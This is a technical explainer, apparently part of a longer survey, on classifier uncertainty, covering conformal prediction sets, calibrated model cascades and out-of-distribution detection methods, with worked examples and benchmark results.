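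The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Poor probabilities only make the sets larger than necessary. But the guarantee is an average, so the sets might contain the true class for 99% of harmless moles and only 60% of melanomas and still meet the target.

The predicted class stays available as the most probable member of the set, and the software can use the size of the set to decide when to abstain. It might answer when the set has one member and refer the case to a doctor otherwise. Occasionally the set is empty because even the predicted class falls below the cutoff, and those cases should also go to the doctor.

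Adaptive prediction sets instead add classes from the most to the least probable until their total probability reaches a cutoff, so the sets tend to be larger for difficult inputs. A regularised version penalises large sets.

Temperature scaling changes the size of these sets. With a cutoff of 0.95, the adaptive set for (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) needs all three classes. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), and two classes are enough. The user has to refit the cutoff at the new temperature, which usually offsets only part of the change. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) gives a theoretical reason by deriving an upper bound on the expected size of adaptive sets and showing that this bound falls as the temperature falls.

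Calibrating an overconfident network requires a temperature above 1, which should tend to make adaptive sets larger. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) reports that, for simple, adaptive and regularised sets, the choice of temperature involves a trade-off between the average size of the sets and how evenly the guarantee holds across classes. A clinic worried about melanomas may accept larger sets in return for a more even guarantee. It can use one temperature for the sets and another for the probabilities it shows to doctors, provided it chooses the temperature for the sets on different examples from those that set the cutoff.

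### Passing doubtful inputs to a larger model

The input that a classifier declines can go to a larger and more expensive model instead of a person. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, use calibrated confidence to decide which inputs to pass on:

1. Calibrate both models on labelled examples, with temperature scaling for image classifiers and Platt scaling for language models.
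2. Sort the examples into equally full bins by the small model's confidence.
3. In each bin, subtract the small model's average confidence from the large model's. The result estimates how much accuracy the large model would add.
4. Keep the small model's answer in the bins where this advantage is smallest, and call the large model for the rest.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 inputs fall into bins where the small model is right 570 times and the large one 576 times. On the other 400, the small model is right 200 times and the large one 320 times. The cascade keeps the small model's answers on the 600 and runs the large model only on the other 400, so it gets 570 + 320 = 890 right, compared with 770 for the small model alone and 896 for the large one alone.

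Ordinary abstention only requires ranking one model's answers by confidence, but comparing two models requires calibration to put their confidences on a common scale. On held-out data, calibration lowered the expected calibration error of an ImageNet classifier from 0.262 to 0.030 and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on exam questions from 0.183 to 0.090. The Llama model's remaining error is still large compared with the advantage of 0.01 in the first group of the example.

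Hao and colleagues found that cascades of a small and a large model saved computation with almost no loss of accuracy, and that a cascade of two strong ImageNet classifiers was more accurate than either alone. They also found that the difference in uncalibrated confidence was a useful guide, but that calibration made the decisions more stable. A user could also skip calibration and compare how often each model is right in each bin on the labelled examples.

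Unlike abstention, a cascade can change the class the user receives. In the example, at least 120 of the 400 inputs passed to the large model get a different answer. A hospital that had validated only the small model's predictions would also have to validate the large model and the rule for choosing between them before using the cascade.

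## Detecting inputs from outside the training distribution

A larger model can correct a smaller one's mistake only if it can output the correct label. If the only classes in both models are cat, dog and horse, neither can correctly classify a photograph of a fox. A photograph of a cat in fog is also unlike the training data, but its correct label is one of the three classes, and the classifier may well predict it.

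### Changed appearance and unseen classes

Covariate shift is a change in how the inputs look, and semantic shift is the arrival of new classes. Calibration keeps its usual meaning under covariate shift. For example, the classifier should correctly classify 60% of the foggy photographs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.6. For inputs from an unseen class, every answer is wrong, so the only calibrated confidence is 0, which softmax cannot output.

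A deployed classifier receives both familiar inputs and inputs from classes it wasn't trained on. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 familiar inputs and gets 900 of them right. If it also assigns 0.9 to 200 photographs from unseen classes, all of those predictions are wrong, so only 900 of 1,200 are right and the calibrated confidence is 0.75. With 1,000 such photographs, it is 0.45. The calibrated confidence therefore depends on how often unseen classes appear, which can't be estimated from a calibration set of familiar inputs.

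Most work on unseen classes therefore builds a detector instead of improving calibration. A detector is a score with a threshold that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so someone has to decide which inputs count as familiar. *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), counts only unseen classes as unfamiliar in its standard tests. Its "full-spectrum" tests add corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs, which count as familiar because they still show known classes. All the current methods they tried had serious trouble with the full-spectrum tests.

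### False alarms

A post-hoc detector runs alongside the trained classifier and accepts or rejects each input without changing the classifier's label. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.18%, for every such detector. But that figure includes correct labels on inputs that the detector would reject.

Users often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and wrongly rejects the other 5%. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 1% of them from unseen classes, and the detector rejects half of those. It makes 50 correct rejections and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones, so 91% of its rejections are false. Even if it rejected all 100 inputs from unseen classes, 83% of its rejections would be false.

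| Share of unfamiliar inputs | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 1% | 495 | 50 | 91% |
| 10% | 450 | 500 | 47% |
| 50% | 250 | 2,500 | 9% |

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so they don't show how that rate affects a detector's results in use. Benchmarks tend to include a far larger share of unfamiliar inputs than most classifiers would meet. One of the ImageNet tests in OpenOOD pairs 45,000 familiar photographs with 49,000 unfamiliar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier benchmark as unrealistic because it uses equal numbers of both.

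The harm from false alarms depends on which familiar inputs they flag. If the classifier is right on 80% of familiar inputs and false alarms are equally likely for right and wrong predictions, the 495 false alarms in the example withhold 396 right answers and 99 wrong ones. The detector then happens to stop more mistakes on familiar inputs (99) than unfamiliar inputs (50). When unfamiliar inputs are this rare, a score that also separates right from wrong predictions on familiar inputs may be more useful than one that is slightly better at detecting new classes.

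### Three scores from the logits

The simplest detectors use only the logits z_1, …, z_K:

- The largest softmax value is the ordinary confidence.
- The largest logit is the same quantity before softmax.
- The energy score is log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), the energy from energy-based scaling with its sign reversed.

Higher values mean more familiar inputs for all three, and a simple identity connects them:

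log(largest softmax value) = largest logit − energy score.

The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits, so the confidence reflects only how far the predicted class stands out. The other two scores also reflect how strong the evidence for the known classes is. Two examples show the difference:

| Logits for cat, dog and horse | Largest softmax value | Largest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
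| (4, 4, 0) | 0.50 | 4 | 4.70 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 2 | 2.24 |

The first input could be a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the second an object that looks faintly like a cat. Confidence ranks the object as more familiar than the photograph, while the other two scores reverse that order.

A score computed only from the logits cannot flag an unfamiliar input whose logits look confident. *CORE* (2026) attributes this to the output layer, which uses only part of the embedding. Photographs A and B in the earlier two-number example had identical logits, so all three scores are the same for both, although B was more than four times as far from its neighbours. Distance scores also use the rest of the embedding, but *CORE* points out that they mix it with the part that already determines the logits, so a distance can be large or small for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

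### Outputs against distance on one benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compared these scores in 2023. Each set of familiar photographs in their benchmark comes with two groups of unfamiliar ones. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains similar small photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones:

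| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| … after temperature scaling | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.771 | 0.876 |
| Largest logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| kNN distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
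| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ReAct and ASH change the embedding and then compute an energy score from it. ReAct caps unusually large activations, and ASH sets small activations to zero and enlarges the rest.

No method was best on every dataset. The kNN distance was the best on CIFAR-10, but it did worse than plain confidence on the near ImageNet data. ASH was the best on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis distance can probably do better than its result here, since Müller and Hein showed only in 2025 that normalising the embeddings improves it on ImageNet networks.

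The large gap between near and far data on ImageNet arises partly because Zhang's team grouped the datasets by how well detectors did on them. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so the team could not easily judge which other classes were similar to them. On CIFAR-10, where they grouped the datasets by content, the gap is only two to six points.

Researchers still use this benchmark. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses the same datasets and the networks released with it. But some of the familiar photographs are mislabeled. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collects verified label errors from ImageNet's own validation set and reuses them as unfamiliar inputs close to the known classes. Ordinary benchmarks treat those photographs as familiar, so they record a false alarm when a detector correctly flags one.

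### Catalyst and methods that alter activations

An embedding also leaves out information. In a typical convolutional network, the last convolutional layer produces a small grid of activations for each channel, and the network averages each grid to get one entry of the embedding. A grid with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average as one with 1, 1, 1 and 1, so replacing one with the other changes neither the logits nor any distance between embeddings.

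Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, use statistics of the grids to adjust an existing score:

1. For each channel, take the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum of the grid.
2. Cap each of these values at a limit c.
3. Add up the capped values over all channels to get a factor γ.
4. Multiply the existing score by γ, or divide by γ if the score is a distance.

Unfamiliar images tend to have a smaller γ, which gives them a lower familiarity score or a larger distance. The team chose c by checking how well the result separated familiar images from noisy copies of them. This method requires no examples of unseen classes.

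Catalyst reads the activations without changing them, so the predicted class stays the same. Combining it with ReAct can change the predicted class, because ReAct caps large activations. Suppose an embedding is (5, 2, 2), the cat logit is the first entry, and the dog logit is the sum of the other two. The logits are 5 and 4, so the network predicts cat. If ReAct caps activations at 3, the logits become 3 and 4, which would make the prediction dog. The software therefore has to take the class from the original logits and use the altered ones only for the score.

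Hassan's team tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet against photographs of plants, textures, and two collections of scenes. The table shows the average share of unfamiliar images that each score accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar ones:

| Score | Alone | With Catalyst, using channel means |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 57.5% | 28.4% |
| kNN distance | 64.1% | 31.1% |
| ReAct | 30.8% | 17.0% |

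SCALE, the best earlier method in the team's comparison, accepted 21.9%. However, these test sets are far from ImageNet's classes. In the team's near test, where detectors had to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, Catalyst was only marginally better than SCALE. The team suggests that the network represents the two datasets too similarly.

It's also unclear how much of the ImageNet gain comes from information that averaging had discarded. Each channel's mean is already an entry in the embedding, so γ computed from means is roughly the embedding's overall size. The maximum and standard deviation do add information, but using either worked slightly worse on this network. The discarded information did help on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, where the energy score's FPR95 fell from 35.5% to 24.9% with means and to 16.6% with maxima.

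The kNN comparison has two weaknesses. The paper's formula doesn't normalise the embeddings, a step that made a large difference for Sun and colleagues on ImageNet, so the baseline may be too weak. Some of the reported AUROC values are also impossible given the FPR95 values. On textures, an FPR95 of 16.3% limits AUROC to at most 1 − 0.05 × 0.163 = 0.992, but the paper reports 0.994. The FPR95 values look more plausible.

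### The case against using a classifier as a detector

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al.) argues that a better score will not solve the problem of detecting these inputs, because training only requires a classifier to learn what separates its own classes. A distance score measures how unusual an embedding is, and an output score measures how uncertain the label is, but neither shows whether the input came from another distribution.

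Their simplest case is the network described earlier, which embedded dogs among cats. It correctly classified 95% of test images from its own classes, but Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

To test how well embeddings from larger networks could separate familiar from unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on embeddings of both kinds and tested it on new images of each. A real detector never has examples of the unfamiliar class to learn from. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups for any of four ImageNet networks. With DINOv2's ViT-G/14, a much larger model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a set of unseen classes chosen to resemble ImageNet.

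This error may be reducible, although the paper calls it irreducible. A curved boundary might separate groups that a straight one can't, and earlier layers may retain differences that the last hidden layer has lost. For example, Lee and colleagues detected far more images of house numbers using several layers than using the last layer alone.

#### Which directions matter

Even if the embeddings do differ, a detector can separate them poorly if it also measures many directions in which they don't. Suppose familiar embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 independent directions, and an unseen class varies in the same way but is shifted by 5 in one direction. A detector that used only that direction would separate the two groups almost perfectly. The squared Mahalanobis distance instead adds up the squared deviations in all 100. It averages 100 for familiar inputs, with a standard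 deviation of 14, and 125 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 17, so the AUROC drops to about 0.87.

Li and colleagues measured this effect by restricting Mahalanobis distance to the directions that worked best for each unfamiliar dataset, which raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But for a small vision transformer, the directions that best detected ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and plants, so choosing the best directions would require knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar inputs to expect.

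A detector fitted to recognize one kind of unfamiliar image can fail on another. In a later experiment, reported in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) fitted a detector that weighs the Mahalanobis distances from several layers of a vision transformer. When they fitted it to tell CIFAR-100 images from scenes, it detected new scenes with an AUROC of 0.99. When they used house numbers instead of scenes for fitting, its AUROC on scenes was 0.03, meaning that it ranked a scene as more familiar than a CIFAR-100 image in 97% of pairs. The same change did no harm on VGG16, an older convolutional network.

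A classifier with an added "anything else" class can still miss unfamiliar inputs that look more like a known class than like the extra class's training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar but missed hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

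#### Doubt about the label

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one of its classes. Networks' predictions for these photographs are rightly uncertain, even though the photographs come from the training distribution. Output-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, networks gave predictions for pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as much confidence as predictions for ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks, output-based score thresholds that accepted 95% of images from the training distribution also accepted, on average, over 60% of images from outside it.

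In one of the paper's examples, a language model trained on sentence pairs from MultiNLI accepted over 95% of pairs from SNLI, which the paper counts as a failure. This example fits the argument less well than the others because SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI. The SNLI pairs therefore have correct answers, and accepting one is a mistake only when the model gets it wrong.

Adding the normalised distance and confidence scores improved detection of textures for some networks, but didn't clearly help on ImageNet-OOD or plants. Both scores fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same embeddings.

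### How far the argument reaches

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, largely agrees with this diagnosis but shows that some poor results have a simpler cause. A detector that switches off parts of a network and measures the response had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned memos, well below chance. The network's training data and the detector's reference data both included memos, so scoring them as familiar was correct. When Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911. The AUROC also rose from 0.555 to 0.937 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.634 to 0.924 for kNN distance.

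kNN distances detected three other document types, each withheld from training in the same way, with AUROCs between 0.849 and 0.902, so detecting a similar unseen class is sometimes quite feasible. Detection failed on newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, where every detector without examples of the new class scored between 0.51 and 0.60, although a linear classifier given such examples reached 0.882. Across 19 settings without the fault, no ordinary detector matched a linear classifier given such examples. The fault also cannot explain the cat-and-dog result, because that network had never seen a dog.

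Li and colleagues treat mild changes in appearance separately, such as noisy images or scans from another hospital. They note that users may want the classifier to handle these changes, and that flagging them may not be useful. The two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to give uncertain predictions on unrelated images, it became better at detecting most unseen classes, but its accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%.

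Calibration under a mild shift only requires knowing how often the classifier is right on inputs like the current one. The classifier's uncertainty about the label helps estimate this, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Overlap between the embeddings of shifted inputs and training inputs is often harmless too. If photos of cats in fog have the same embeddings as photos of cats in clear air, the network classifies both equally well, and its confidence should not be lower for the foggy ones.

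Two of the difficulties remain. Photographs of cats in fog may land among clear photographs of dogs, in which case the network classifies them as dogs and their distance from the training data looks normal. A correction fitted on clear photographs also still relies on an assumption about how quickly accuracy falls with distance in fog. DAC's results are consistent with this, since it improved average calibration on clean and corrupted photographs in almost every comparison but barely helped to detect unseen household objects. The argument is therefore a strong objection to using distance to detect unseen classes, but a much weaker one to using it for calibration when the classes stay the same.

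### One score for mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

A single score that caught both ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar inputs would be convenient. Capelli and colleagues propose one, called MACS, which checks whether the network's layers point towards the predicted class in the usual way:

1. Compress the activations of each chosen layer into a short vector.
2. Find which clusters of training vectors it belongs to.
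3. Convert the clusters into class probabilities, using the share of each class among their training examples.
4. Compare these probabilities, across all layers, with the typical pattern for the predicted class. The score is the cosine similarity between the two.

Suppose two layers typically give cat, dog and horse probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) when the network correctly predicts cat. The network also labels a new photograph cat, but the layers give (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The photograph keeps its label but scores 0.77, compared with 1 for a perfect match, because the earlier layer gave dog the highest probability.

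The team fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and measured the AUROC for telling correct predictions from mistakes, and familiar images from scenes and house numbers:

| Score | Mistakes | Scenes | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| MACS | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Confidence was best at finding mistakes, and Mahalanobis distance was best at detecting scenes. MACS ranked between them on both tasks. On VGG16, Mahalanobis distance was worse than chance at finding mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.46.

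Each method used a single threshold, set to accept 95% of correct predictions on familiar images. On the transformer, MACS then accepted 55% of the mistakes, 40% of the scenes and 34% of the house numbers, while confidence accepted 57%, 49% and 34%, respectively. On average across 12 kinds of input, including images altered to deceive the network, MACS accepted 53% and confidence accepted 60%.

Five of those 12 kinds are CIFAR-100 images with increasing corruption, and the study counts accepting any of these images as a failure, even if the classifier labels it correctly. A method can therefore raise its average by rejecting images the classifier gets right. MACS also nearly doubled the running time on the transformer and nearly quadrupled it on VGG16, whereas confidence adds no running time.

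In principle one number can cover both risks, since for any input

P(correct) = P(familiar) × P(correct given familiar).

An input with a 90% chance of being familiar, and a 50% chance of being classified correctly if it is, has the same 45% chance of a correct prediction as an input with those two probabilities swapped. Someone who only accepts or rejects predictions can treat the two inputs alike. AURC and AUGRC evaluate this kind of decision, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* uses them as its main metrics for comparing detectors.

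A reviewer would handle a suspected mistake on a familiar input differently from an unfamiliar input. If the label is wrong, the familiar input probably belongs to another known class, while the unfamiliar one probably belongs to a class the classifier has never seen. Separate scores preserve this distinction, and each can use whatever works best for its task, as in the two-threshold approach of Li, Sha and colleagues. However, using two thresholds raises the risk of false alarms. If each accepts 95% of familiar inputs, together they may reject up to 10%. Setting each to accept 97.5% limits the total rejected to at most 5%, but lets more mistakes and unfamiliar inputs through.
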